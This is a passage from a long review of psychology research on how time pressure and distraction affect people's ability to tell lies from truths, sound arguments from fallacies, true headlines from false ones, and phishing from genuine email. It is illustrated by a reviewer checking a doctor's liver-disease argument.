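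Students who decided later called fewer speakers truthful (a correlation of −0.29) but were no more accurate overall (−0.01). They tended to catch more lies (0.24) and recognise fewer truths (−0.14), although neither correlation was statistically reliable. Masip and colleagues interpret the results as showing that viewers gradually became better at distinguishing lies from truths. The unchanged overall accuracy suggests instead that the late deciders were harder to convince.

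The study also didn't set deadlines. The students chose when to decide, so trusting people may have decided earlier. They had to recall when they had made up their minds, and everyone saw the whole interview before answering. Still, the study shows that people can take more than two minutes to judge a speaker and be right only 54% of the time.

Masip and colleagues cite other work that is more favorable to their view. Granhag and Strömwall found that people became more accurate when they judged the same speaker a second time, after watching two more interviews. But those interviews took place days after the first, so the viewers had more evidence as well as more time. The speakers' memories may also have changed.

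Divided attention might also harm judgement by making observers rely more on the speaker's manner, because following a story and checking whether it makes sense takes working memory. Bond and DePaulo's figures give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. People who saw silent video got about 50.5% right, compared with 54% for those who could also hear the speaker. In experiments that compared the two directly, people also did better with a written transcript than with silent video. So an observer who stopped following the words altogether would lose three or four percentage points of accuracy on average, which is nearly all of her advantage over guessing.

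Distraction may also make people more trusting. Masip and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Millar and Millar in which truth bias was stronger when people had less mental capacity to spare.

A recent experiment found a much larger effect on accuracy. In *The Effect of the Interviewer's Cognitive Load* (2025), Giorgianni, Vrij and colleagues asked 120 people to imagine that they were police officers questioning someone about a secret mission. Half watched a video with sound, and half only listened, which the researchers expected to be less demanding. The listeners were right 61.7% of the time and the viewers 35%. Listeners also proposed more follow-up questions, and more good ones, but remembered no more of what was said than viewers did.

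Load probably does not explain this gap. The two groups reported equal mental effort, and even if their effort did differ, so did what they could see. People too busy to judge should also score about 50%, but the viewers scored 35%. They seem to have been misled, since they believed half of the liars but only a fifth of the truth-tellers. The study used only six speakers, and each participant judged one of them, a kind of design that Levine, Daiku and Masip warn against. In Bond and DePaulo's much larger collection of studies, accuracy did not differ reliably between audio alone and video with sound.

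The experiment does offer some support for Street. People playing police officers believed only 35% of the speakers they watched and 42% of those they heard, although half were honest. They leaned towards disbelief, the pattern Levine has never seen in his own data.

A better way to study load is to keep the interview the same and vary the observer's task. Giorgianni and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Hanway and colleagues in which everyone watched the same recorded interview. People who had to follow it carefully and think of further questions remembered it less accurately than people given no instructions. An interviewer who is planning her next question may therefore miss the detail that would contradict a later answer.

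Most research on cognitive load in interviews concerns the person answering the questions. Interviewers may give suspects a harder task, hoping that liars will struggle more than truth-tellers, which would make lying easier to predict from the available cues. Load on the observer doesn't change those cues and can only affect how well the observer uses them. The same extra task could therefore improve an observer's judgments if the liar has to do it, but worsen them if the observer does.

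## The view that people are good at judging arguments put to them by others

Being bad at spotting liars would matter less if people were good at judging what they are told. The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier think people are fairly good at this, especially when they disagree with the speaker. If they are right, the reviewer of the liver argument has an advantage over the doctor who wrote it, because she is checking someone else's reasoning.

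### Why listeners should be careful

People learn most of what they know from others, who may be mistaken or want to mislead them. In *Epistemic vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Mercier and others argue that people must have mental mechanisms for filtering what they hear, since otherwise listening would not be worth the risk. Sperber and colleagues think dishonesty is a bigger danger than incompetence, because a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly. This view is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's claim that understanding a statement means believing it.

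Mercier and Sperber extended the idea to reasoning in 2011. They wrote that psychologists had studied how people reason but had said little about why. Their argumentative theory holds that people reason mainly to persuade others and to decide whether to be persuaded. A speaker can start with a weak argument, since the listener's objections will show what needs fixing, but a listener who accepts a weak argument may be misled. The theory therefore predicts that people will be lazy about their own arguments and careful about other people's. Mercier, in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology*, argues that the resulting biases are hazardous for someone reasoning alone, but can lead people to divide the work sensibly in a discussion.

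The reviewer gets only part of this arrangement, because she can check the doctor's argument, but thirty seconds is too short for her to object and wait for a better one.

Trust in the speaker also matters in this theory, but indirectly. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that people will try harder to understand the reasons of someone they respect, but that with equal effort they should reach the same verdict whoever is speaking. For example, a sound mathematical proof is just as convincing from a dishonest person. When Mercier, Sperber and their colleagues gave people equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, the source did not seem to affect how people rated the arguments. A deadline limits effort, however, so this result may not hold for hurried readers.

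### Rejecting one's own arguments

People's own arguments may differ in quality from the ones they hear, so comparing how they treat the two is not a fair test of the theory. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) solved this problem in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by getting people to judge their own arguments without realizing the arguments were theirs.

In the first experiment, 237 Americans answered five short logic problems online and explained each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the researchers told people they had given a different answer from the one they chose, and presented their real answer and explanation as someone else's.

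About half of the participants later said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of the others, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. A second experiment with 174 people had similar results (58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones).

These rates give a d′ of about 0.6 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second, with a slight bias towards rejecting arguments. This is much better than people usually do at detecting lies, but participants still accepted about a third of the bad arguments.

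The second experiment also showed that people did little to check their arguments as they wrote them. They first gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Writing the argument was already their second look at the problems, so the later improvement was probably not just due to repetition.

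In the first experiment, 64% of participants who had solved the problem noticed the switch, compared with 41% of those who had not. Discover Magazine's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that participants who missed the switch had not paid much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Inattention could explain why they wrote poor arguments, but not why they then judged those arguments better than chance.

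A more serious problem is that the researchers had told these participants that the right answer was the one they had originally given, so anyone who rejected their own bad argument did so by keeping that answer. Some may have recognised the answer as right without seeing what was wrong with the argument. A reviewer doesn't have the correct conclusion to compare with the faulty one.

The switch also changed two things at once, since people thought both that the argument was someone else's and that they disagreed with it. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement matters. They cite research on belief bias in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted most arguments for it, good or bad, even though the arguments were not their own.

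The theory is therefore much less reassuring when the reviewer already suspects liver disease. She may be as easy on the doctor's argument as on her own. If she doubts the diagnosis, she will probably examine the argument more closely, but a deadline could cut that short. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker.

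Disagreement does not always lead to fair scrutiny either. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports three experiments in which people's prior beliefs about a political topic affected their ratings of arguments more than the arguments' quality did.

### How strong is a fallacy?

Trouche and colleagues used problems with right answers, but most everyday arguments don't have one, so researchers need another standard for deciding whether people judge them well. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) propose probability theory in *The rationality of informal argumentation*. They apply it to informal fallacies, such as circular arguments and arguments from ignorance, and argue that the same type of argument can be strong or weak depending on its content.

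An argument from ignorance treats a lack of evidence against a claim as support for it. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The first is silly, but doctors and regulators routinely use the second.

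Bayes' rule gives the probability that the drug is safe after a trial has found no side effects:

P(safe | none found) = P(none found | safe) × P(safe) / [P(none found | safe) × P(safe) + P(none found | harmful) × P(harmful)]

Suppose the drug has a 70% chance of being safe before the trial, and a trial of a safe drug has only a 90% chance of finding no side effects, because patients sometimes fall ill for other reasons. In the strong version of the argument, the trial is large and would miss a harmful drug's side effects only 5% of the time. If it finds none, the probability that the drug is safe rises to 0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3), or about 98%. In the weak version, the trial is small and would miss them 80% of the time. The same result then raises the probability only to 0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 72%, barely above the original 70%.

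Both versions can be written in the same words: "No one has found any side effects, so the drug is safe." They differ in how likely the trial was to find a side effect if there was one. The ghost argument fails because nobody would have proved that ghosts don't exist even if they don't, so the lack of a proof is almost no evidence that they exist. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook examples are weak, but that nothing is wrong with this way of reasoning in general.

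The liver argument is similar. The reviewer can tell from the text alone that a raised enzyme level doesn't prove the patient has the disease. How strongly it supports the diagnosis depends on how common a raised level is among people without the disease. Suppose that 5% of such patients have the disease and that all of them have a raised level. If 1% of the others also have a raised level, a patient who has one has about an 84% chance of having the disease. If 20% of the others do, the chance is about 21%. The doctor didn't give the rate for patients without the disease, and the reviewer can't work it out from the paragraph.

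People respond to the factors that matter in this account. In their first experiment, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on four topics, including whether to privatise public transport. Participants rated how convinced a listener should be, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 5.6 when the evidence came from a reliable source, such as a research body, and 3.2 when it came from an unreliable one, such as street interviews. Positive arguments scored slightly higher than negative ones (4.5 against 4.3), and ratings changed only slightly when the listener was already fairly convinced.

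Their second experiment tested arguments of the ghost type, which conclude that something is so because nobody has said it isn't. For example, someone organising a staff picnic might be asked whether Smith is coming and reply that he hasn't said he isn't. This is weak evidence that Smith is coming if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but strong evidence if everyone has. The experiment used other examples that differ in how complete the records are likely to be, such as library catalogues, train timetables and newspaper archives. The 72 students rated this type of argument 3.4 out of 10 on average, but 6.2 when it concerned a library catalogue that did not list a book as missing.

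Hahn and colleagues have good evidence that people don't treat all arguments of a given type alike. But in the first experiment each person rated every version, which made the differences easy to notice. Rating a weak argument lower than a strong one is also easier than deciding whether to act on it. A reviewer could rank the two drug arguments correctly and still approve both. None of these experiments put participants under time pressure.

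### Distraction and the quality of arguments

Research on persuasion provides more evidence about limited attention. In the 1960s, psychologists thought that distraction made messages more persuasive because it kept people from thinking of objections. Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock pointed out in 1976 that the effect should depend on the message. Distraction should make weak arguments more persuasive, since they mostly prompt objections, but make strong ones less persuasive, since they mostly prompt favourable thoughts.

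In one experiment, students listened to a weak or a strong message about university tuition fees while keeping track of an X that flashed in different parts of a screen. The more often the X flashed, the more persuasive the weak message became and the less persuasive the strong one. Gilbert's theory that distraction mainly stops people from rejecting claims doesn't explain why the strong message lost support. Distraction seems to have made the students worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

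Petty and John Cacioppo later developed this work into the elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who are able and motivated to do so take the "central route", and the quality of the arguments largely determines whether they are persuaded. Other people take the "peripheral route" and rely more on things like the speaker's expertise or their own mood. Distraction reduces people's ability to think about a message, and they are more motivated to do so when the topic affects them.

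Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter, covering 134 effects, broadly supported the model's main prediction. Critics object that the model is so flexible it is hard to refute. A person's mood, for example, can count as an argument, a peripheral cue or a source of bias. Others think persuasion involves only one process, which handles both easy and difficult information.

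Albarracin and Wyer (2001), in *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, looked more closely at what distraction disrupts. In one experiment, 83 students had five minutes to read a newsletter of about 650 words in favour of introducing comprehensive exams for undergraduates at their university. Its arguments were either strong (for example, that graduates would earn higher starting salaries) or weak (for example, that anxiety would improve students' performance). Some students read it against quiet coffee-shop noise. Others also heard a loud recording of a male student trying to get to know a female student. A later experiment gave 164 students ten minutes but was otherwise the same.

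The table shows how much more favourable students were towards voting for the exams after strong arguments than after weak ones, on a scale from −5 to +5.

| Time to read | Quiet background | Loud conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.61 | 0.62 |
| 10 minutes | 1.05 | 1.10 |

With five minutes, distraction removed most of the effect of argument quality. Yet distracted students still judged the consequences in the strong newsletter more likely than those in the weak one, and the difference was as large as it was for the other students. They had apparently taken in the separate points but not used them to reach an overall view. Their mood mattered more. Distracted students who had just written about a happy experience and drunk a Coke were more favourable than those who had written about something infuriating and drunk bitter tonic water.

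Albarracin and Wyer conclude that extra time eliminated the effect of distraction on how students used the arguments. The table only partly supports this. Distracted students responded a little more to argument quality when they had ten minutes, but the gap closed mainly because undistracted students responded much less. The researchers suggest that the undistracted students used the time to think of their own objections to the exams. Some of the difference could also be chance, since the two time limits were tested in separate experiments. Even five minutes is generous for 650 words, so the results are weak evidence about reading in a hurry.

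The "strong" newsletters in this research mostly promised better consequences, which does not make their arguments sound. When students had five minutes and no distraction, the strong and weak versions differed by 4.3 points in how desirable students found the consequences, but by only 2.1 in how likely they found them. A claim that exams will raise salaries may be attractive but completely unsupported. A writer trying to get a bad argument past a reviewer would want it to be "strong" in this sense.

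Large replications have tested motivation instead of distraction, by comparing people who differ in need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* describes Many Labs 3, in which 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, by the equivalent of about 0.4 standard deviations. Unlike in the original study, the size of this difference did not depend reliably on need for cognition. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then changed the procedure and found that it did. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017), Ebersole and colleagues repeated the changed version with 1,219 people at nine sites. They also found that need for cognition mattered, but the effect was much smaller and explained only about 2% of the variation in people's responses.

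Motivation seems to have the effect the model predicts, but a modest one. The 1976 result about distraction fits the wider literature, but no study has replicated it on this scale.

### Reasons that only sound like reasons

Some experiments suggest that people sometimes respond to the form of a reason without considering its content. In a 1978 study, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request without a reason, and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why the person should go first.

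Each group had only about fifteen people, so the rise from 60% to 93% amounts to five people. When the person asking had twenty pages, the empty reason made no difference (24% agreed with or without it), while a real reason, being in a rush, raised agreement to 42%. People may not bother to assess a reason when little is at stake. Valerie Folkes's partial replication in 1985 also suggested that people were paying attention, since their responses depended on whether the reason was within the control of the person asking.

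Impressive wording may be a bigger problem for a reviewer. Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed in 2008 that irrelevant remarks about the brain made bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to people without expertise in neuroscience, but not to experts. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found a similar effect in 2015, but for good explanations as well as bad ones. Adding pictures of brains made no further difference. If irrelevant detail raises all ratings equally, it makes readers more accepting without making them worse at telling good explanations from bad.

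In 2015, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues went further by asking people to rate the profundity of meaningless but grammatical sentences made up of randomly chosen buzzwords. Many people found at least some of them profound, especially people who did poorly on problems like the one about the bat and the ball. That link suggests that deliberation may help, but it comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't show how one person would do with less time.

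### Spotting fallacies on a first impression

Few experiments have directly tested how people judge informal fallacies under a deadline or a memory load. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (2022), in *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy?*, come close, although they used only instructions about how to think. They asked 58 Finnish volunteers to call short arguments strong or weak. One fallacy was that cat owners must be more easygoing than other people because stroking cats relieves stress. After 60 arguments, the researchers asked half of the volunteers to go by first impressions and the other half to think as carefully as they could. Everyone then judged another 60.

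People going by first impressions answered about a third faster than before. Their d′, a measure of how well they told strong arguments from weak ones, fell by 0.13, while the careful group's rose by 0.03. Both groups became slightly more inclined to call arguments strong. Neither change differed significantly between the groups.

This is only slightly reassuring for hurried reviewers, because the experiment was small. The results are compatible with no loss at all, but also with first impressions lowering d′ by as much as 0.6 compared with careful thought. People also made few mistakes, so the arguments may have been too easy. Before the analysis, the researchers had removed items that expert screeners found ambiguous or disagreed about, which are probably the hardest to judge quickly. Participants could also still take longer over arguments they found difficult.

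People typically took about twelve seconds to give a wrong answer, compared with eight for a right one, and their mouse cursors tended to drift towards the right answer before they chose the wrong one. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri think this shows that people can sense a fallacy intuitively, much as De Neys proposes for logic.

A larger study, *On being drawn to different types of arguments* (Svedholm-Häkkinen and Hietanen, 2025), gives this idea only partial support. It tested 249 people with arguments whose strength sometimes conflicted with what they believed. People made more mistakes when the two conflicted. On those arguments, right answers took about as long as wrong ones and involved about as much hesitation. Correct answers therefore did not seem to need extra deliberation, but people who made mistakes no longer showed any sign of being especially drawn to the right answer. If a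 reviewer is inclined to believe the diagnosis, hesitation may therefore be a poor guide to whether the argument is bad.

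## Whether time pressure weakens discrimination or changes the readiness to accept

A reviewer who accepts more bad arguments when short of time may have become worse at telling good arguments from bad, like Cal in the table of four reviewers, or she may only have become less strict, like Dee. Telling her to be stricter would restore her accuracy only if she is like Dee.

If, as Gilbert thinks, people need time only to reject statements, time pressure should make them accept more false statements without changing how many true ones they accept. This would reduce both discrimination and strictness. By the formulas for d′ and c, if the z-value for false items rises by 0.2 and the one for true items stays the same, d′ falls by 0.2 and c by 0.1. If people only became less strict, they would accept more true items too. If they only became worse at telling true items from false ones, they would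 accept more false items and fewer true ones. The default-interventionist account instead predicts that time pressure makes people readier to accept believable conclusions and less ready to accept unbelievable ones.

### Belief bias as a difference in threshold

Psychologists first argued about whether discrimination or readiness to accept changes in research on belief bias. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes the 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues that set the pattern for later work. When the conclusion was believable, people accepted 92% of both valid and invalid syllogisms. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of valid syllogisms and 8% of invalid ones. For three decades, most theories took results like these to mean that people reason better about conclusions they doubt.

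In 2010, Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that people's apparent advantage in reasoning about unbelievable conclusions was largely a mistake in measurement. *The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives figures from one of their experiments, in which people accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions, and 68% and 32% of those with unbelievable ones. The gap between valid and invalid is 25 points for believable conclusions and 36 for unbelievable ones, so people seem to reason better about the unbelievable ones. But a gap of the same size reflects better discrimination near the top of the scale than in the middle. The d′ values, which allow for this, are much closer, at 0.80 and 0.94, while c is −0.68 for believable conclusions and 0 for unbelievable ones. Dube and colleagues used confidence ratings, which give a better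 measure of discrimination, and found no difference in it. They concluded that a believable conclusion just makes people readier to say "valid".

This matters for the many experiments that compare problems in which logic and belief agree with problems in which they conflict. In the data above, people were right 77% of the time when the two agreed and 53.5% when they conflicted. They also accepted 73.5% of believable conclusions and 50% of unbelievable ones. Both differences are 23.5 points, and Rotello and Heit show algebraically that they must be equal. A deadline that widens the gap between the two thresholds will therefore lower accuracy on conflict problems even if people can tell valid arguments from invalid ones as well as before.

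Researchers can't use signal detection theory to tell whether a believable conclusion lowers the reader's threshold for accepting an argument or makes every argument for it look stronger by the same amount, because both produce the same answers. Either way, the reviewer of the liver argument should be stricter about diagnoses she already finds likely.

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues combined 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability does not generally affect discrimination, though it seems to for some people, depending on their reasoning ability. They also found that the usual assumption of equal spread fits these data well enough that researchers can estimate discrimination without collecting confidence ratings. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) defend the threshold explanation in *Belief bias is response bias*, using a more elaborate signal detection model.

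Asking people which of two syllogisms is valid avoids the question of thresholds, because a general readiness to say "valid" doesn't help them choose. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, belief had no effect when both syllogisms were on the screen together. When people could see only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. So belief can affect the quality of reasoning, but only under some conditions.

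### Deadlines and syllogisms

Whether believability affects accuracy seems to depend partly on time. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. In their second experiment, the effect disappeared when people had to answer quickly and was also absent in people with lower cognitive ability.

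*Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias*, a doctoral thesis (Trippas, 2013), gives full figures for two experiments with deadlines, the second of which appears to be the published one. In the first, 86 students judged 64 complex syllogisms, and half had ten seconds to read and answer each one. The students with the deadline took about seven seconds on average, compared with eleven for the others. Their discrimination, converted to d′, was about 0.38, compared with 0.45 without the deadline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the same deadline with 85 students, and discrimination fell from about 0.58 to 0.26.

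The deadline did not reliably increase the effect of belief on the threshold in either experiment, although the default-interventionist account predicts that it should. It also did not make students more ready to accept arguments in general. In the second experiment they accepted fewer under the deadline, as people did in Evans, Handley and Bacon's work on conditional arguments. Trippas points out that the 2005 study by Evans and Curtis-Holmes, which reported more belief bias under a deadline, did not use signal detection measures.

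Under a deadline, the students who had scored well on an intelligence test lost nearly all their ability to judge unbelievable conclusions but none of their ability to judge believable ones. The thesis measures accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On unbelievable conclusions, these students scored 0.72 without a deadline and 0.54 with one. On believable conclusions, they scored 0.66 without a deadline and 0.68 with one. Trippas suggests that able students search for a counterexample when a conclusion looks wrong, and that the deadline stops them before they find one.

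If that is right, a capable reviewer who finds the liver diagnosis believable may lose little by hurrying, because she would not have searched for a counterexample anyway. But the result comes from only 18 hurried students and 23 unhurried ones, and the first experiment showed no sign of an effect this large.

In another experiment in the thesis, some students got instructions to answer quickly and follow their gut feeling, but had no time limit. They were about as accurate as students with ordinary instructions. Across both groups, though, the slowest quarter scored 0.74 and the quickest quarter 0.55. The slow students may have been more motivated or more able, so this difference doesn't show that the quick ones would have improved by slowing down.

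### News headlines

Unlike syllogisms, news headlines don't contain everything readers need to judge them, so people have to compare them with what they already know. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, used the two-response method on headlines to settle a dispute about what deliberation is for. Some psychologists, notably Dan Kahan, think people use it to defend their political side, in which case extra thought should make them believe more of the false stories that favour that side. The older view is that extra thought should help people reject false stories, whichever side the stories favour.

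About 600 people judged 16 headlines from social media, half of them false. They had to give a first answer within seven seconds, the average reading time in a pre-test, while remembering a pattern of five dots. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked to give a second answer. About 400 other people judged each headline once, with no restrictions.

People believed false headlines less after thinking again, but their belief in true headlines hardly changed. They favoured headlines that suited their party to the same degree before and after rethinking. The improvement in telling true headlines from false ones was roughly equivalent to a gain of 0.2 in d′, and nearer 0.3 in a separate test with politically neutral headlines.

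Gilbert's theory predicts this one-sided pattern, but the design may have contributed to it, because being asked the same question twice can suggest to people that they were too trusting the first time. The pattern was less one-sided when Bago and colleagues compared the quick first answers with those of the people who answered only once. Quick answers were more favourable to false headlines, but also less favourable to true headlines that suited the other party.

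People who first answered under time pressure were worse at telling true neutral headlines from false ones, even in their final answers, than people who answered only once. The same was true for political headlines that went against their party. Reconsidering may therefore not fully undo a hasty first judgement.

Sultan and colleagues dropped the memory task and compared 378 people who had six seconds to read and answer with 382 who had no limit. The time limit lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6% and discrimination (d′) from 1.44 to 1.17. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, and their thresholds (c) did not differ reliably, at 0.39 without the limit and 0.34 with it. For headlines that readers didn't recognise, these estimates imply that people accepted about 63% of true ones and 13% of false ones without the limit, and 60% and 18% with it. Both kinds of error became more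 common, as expected when discrimination weakens.

Shortcuts had no more influence under the six-second limit than without it, though they should have if haste makes people fall back on them. People were readier to accept headlines that suited their politics, by the same amount in both groups. They were also much readier to accept headlines they thought they had seen before, and this effect was slightly weaker under time pressure.

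Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021), in *Judging fast and slow*, tested the effect of familiarity more directly. In their first experiment, 70 people read obscure trivia, such as how long a wombat takes to digest a meal. Half of the statements were repeats from an earlier task. Each statement appeared for three seconds before the answer buttons did, and one group then had only 0.65 seconds to press "true" or "false". People accepted 61% of repeated statements and 51% of new ones, and the deadline did not change the overall acceptance rate or the gap between repeated and new statements. In two further experiments, which included easier statements, time pressure also did not strengthen the effect of repetition.

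Participants in the first experiment could not tell true trivia from false, so time pressure could not weaken their discrimination. This makes the experiment a fairly clean test of whether time pressure changes the readiness to accept a statement, and the results show no sign that hurried people default to "true". Its one weakness is that three seconds may be long enough to reach a verdict before the buttons appear.

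Shevchenko and colleagues limited only reading time in their phone study. An AI model had rewritten about a third of the news items to include false information, and students rated from 1 to 5 how likely each item was to be accurate. The seven-second limit raised the average rating of false items by about 0.2 points. The average for true items fell by 0.06, which could be chance. The gap between the two averages therefore shrank from 1.09 points to 0.82, while their midpoint rose by only 0.08.

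Under the time limit, the students were less certain about both true and false items. They rated fewer true items "somewhat" or "extremely" likely to be accurate, and fewer false items "extremely unlikely". They were also more likely to click through to the original story after learning that an item was false, perhaps because they wanted to see what they had missed.

The exception among these studies is Puebla and colleagues' experiment, which used a five-digit memory task and no time limit. Participants accepted 9.2% of false COVID-19 headlines under load and 8.4% without it, a difference that is not reliable. Taken at face value, the d′ scores rule out a loss of more than about 0.1, which is much smaller than the loss Sultan found. But participants accepted few of these headlines even without load, so harder ones might have shown a loss.

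### Phishing emails

A phishing email is disguised as a message from a company or colleague to get the reader to hand over money or a password. Unlike with a headline, the evidence for judging it is often on the screen, for example in the sender's address, if the reader looks.

Early work on haste and phishing could not separate discrimination from readiness to accept, which d′ was designed to do. Yan and Gozu asked some people to respond at first glance and others to read carefully, and the careful readers identified more of the phishing emails. But the test included no genuine emails, so the careful readers may just have been more suspicious.

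In *Email fraud*, Helen Jones and her colleagues mixed 18 phishing emails with 18 genuine ones. They told some of their 224 participants that they had five minutes for all 36, about eight seconds each. The others worked at their own pace and took ten to fifteen minutes. Discrimination was 1.00 with the limit and 1.19 without it. The phishing emails that fooled most people used the logos and layout of well-known companies such as Amazon and PayPal. Most people also thought two genuine but badly formatted emails looked fraudulent. The study doesn't report whether the limit changed participants' readiness to accept emails as genuine.

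Sturman, Valenzuela and colleagues (2023), in *The role of cue utilization in the detection of phishing emails*, measured both discrimination and the threshold for accepting an email in two experiments with 191 people each. In one, participants didn't know the study was about phishing, and in the other they knew how many phishing emails to expect. People discriminated better when they had more time. The threshold depended on how many suspicious features the email contained.

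### Comparing the effects

The table puts the results on roughly the same scale. A negative change in d′ means people became worse at telling good items from bad, and a negative change in c means they became more ready to accept items. The figures for Trippas, Bago and colleagues, and Shevchenko and colleagues are approximate conversions from other measures.

| Study | Restriction | Change in d′ | Change in c |
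|---|---|---|---|
| Trippas, first deadline experiment | 10 seconds to read and answer (usual time 11) | −0.07, not reliable | +0.09, not reliable |
| Trippas, second deadline experiment | The same | −0.32 | +0.14 |
| Bago and colleagues, political headlines | 7 seconds to read and answer (average reading time 7), plus a dot pattern | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Sultan and colleagues, headlines | 6 seconds to read and answer (usual time 6.9) | −0.26 | −0.05, not reliable |
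| Shevchenko and colleagues, news items | 7 seconds to read, no limit on answering | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| Nadarevic and colleagues, obscure trivia | 0.65 seconds to answer after 3 seconds of reading (usual time to answer 2.3) | Nothing to lose | No reliable change in the share accepted |
| Puebla and colleagues, health headlines | Five digits to remember, no time limit | −0.02, not reliable | −0.02, not reliable |
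| *Email fraud* | 8 seconds per email (usual time 17 to 25) | −0.19 | Not reported |

Most time limits lowered people's d′ by between 0.2 and 0.3. An unbiased judge who starts at Ann's level and loses 0.25 would make about four more mistakes in every hundred judgements. The threshold for acceptance moved less, and not always in the same direction. The evidence therefore supports a loss of discrimination more than a general shift towards acceptance, although Bago's results could reflect some of both.

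Studies probably disagree partly because their restrictions took away different things. A limit on reading time can keep the reader from seeing the evidence at all. A limit on answering time leaves her with the evidence but less time to search her memory for anything that contradicts it. A memory task leaves her the evidence and the time, but makes it harder to hold several statements in mind and compare them. Headlines are short and require little such comparison, whereas syllogisms require a lot. This could explain why remembering dots made people worse at syllogisms in De Neys's 2006 experiment, while remembering digits made no difference to how people judged headlines in Puebla's. It would also explain why Bago and colleagues, who combined a memory task with a deadline, found no larger loss than Sultan and colleagues did with a deadline alone, although the comparison is loose because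 the two studies used different headlines.

The severity of the time limit explains less than one might expect. Sultan's limit was less than a second shorter than the time people usually took, while the limit in *Email fraud* cut people's time by at least half. The losses were still similar. Perhaps people notice most of what gives a phishing email away in the first few seconds. None of these studies tested progressively shorter limits on the same items, so they don't show where performance would collapse.

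The liver argument takes longer to read than a headline, and to check it the reviewer must keep the enzyme premise in mind while thinking of other patients who might have a raised level. A tight time limit could therefore weaken her discrimination more than it weakened that of Sultan's readers. The second syllogism experiment, which had the largest loss in the table, supports this, but the first doesn't.

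Sultan's figures also show that hurried readers could have kept their acceptance of false headlines at 13%, the level of the unhurried group, by applying a stricter standard. They would then have accepted only about 52% of the true headlines instead of 60%. A hospital might still choose the stricter standard if someone with more time can recheck the arguments its reviewers reject.

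## Whether experts do better when time is short

The hospital could give the liver argument to a liver specialist instead of making its reviewers stricter. On De Neys's model, she is more likely than a layperson to catch the flaw, but a deadline might also reduce her accuracy more. Psychologists disagree about how much expertise helps when time is short. Some think experts recognise at a glance what other people have to work out, so they should keep most of their advantage under a deadline. Others think experience often makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

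Gary Klein is known for the first view and Daniel Kahneman for the second. They spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they report that they disagreed much less than they had expected.

### When to trust an expert's first impression

Klein studied firefighting commanders, expecting them to compare two possible plans, but they usually thought of only one. They recognised the kind of fire from long experience, thought of a response that suited it, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it wouldn't, they changed it or moved on to the next idea. Other researchers in Klein's tradition interviewed nurses who could tell that a newborn baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew, but the interviews revealed a range of signs, some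 not yet in the medical literature.

Kahneman began to doubt expert judgment when he was a psychologist in the Israeli army. He interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. Research on clinicians added to his doubts. In a 1970 study by Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then built a formula to imitate each clinician, and almost every formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The formulas did better because they were consistent, while people often judge the same case differently on different occasions.

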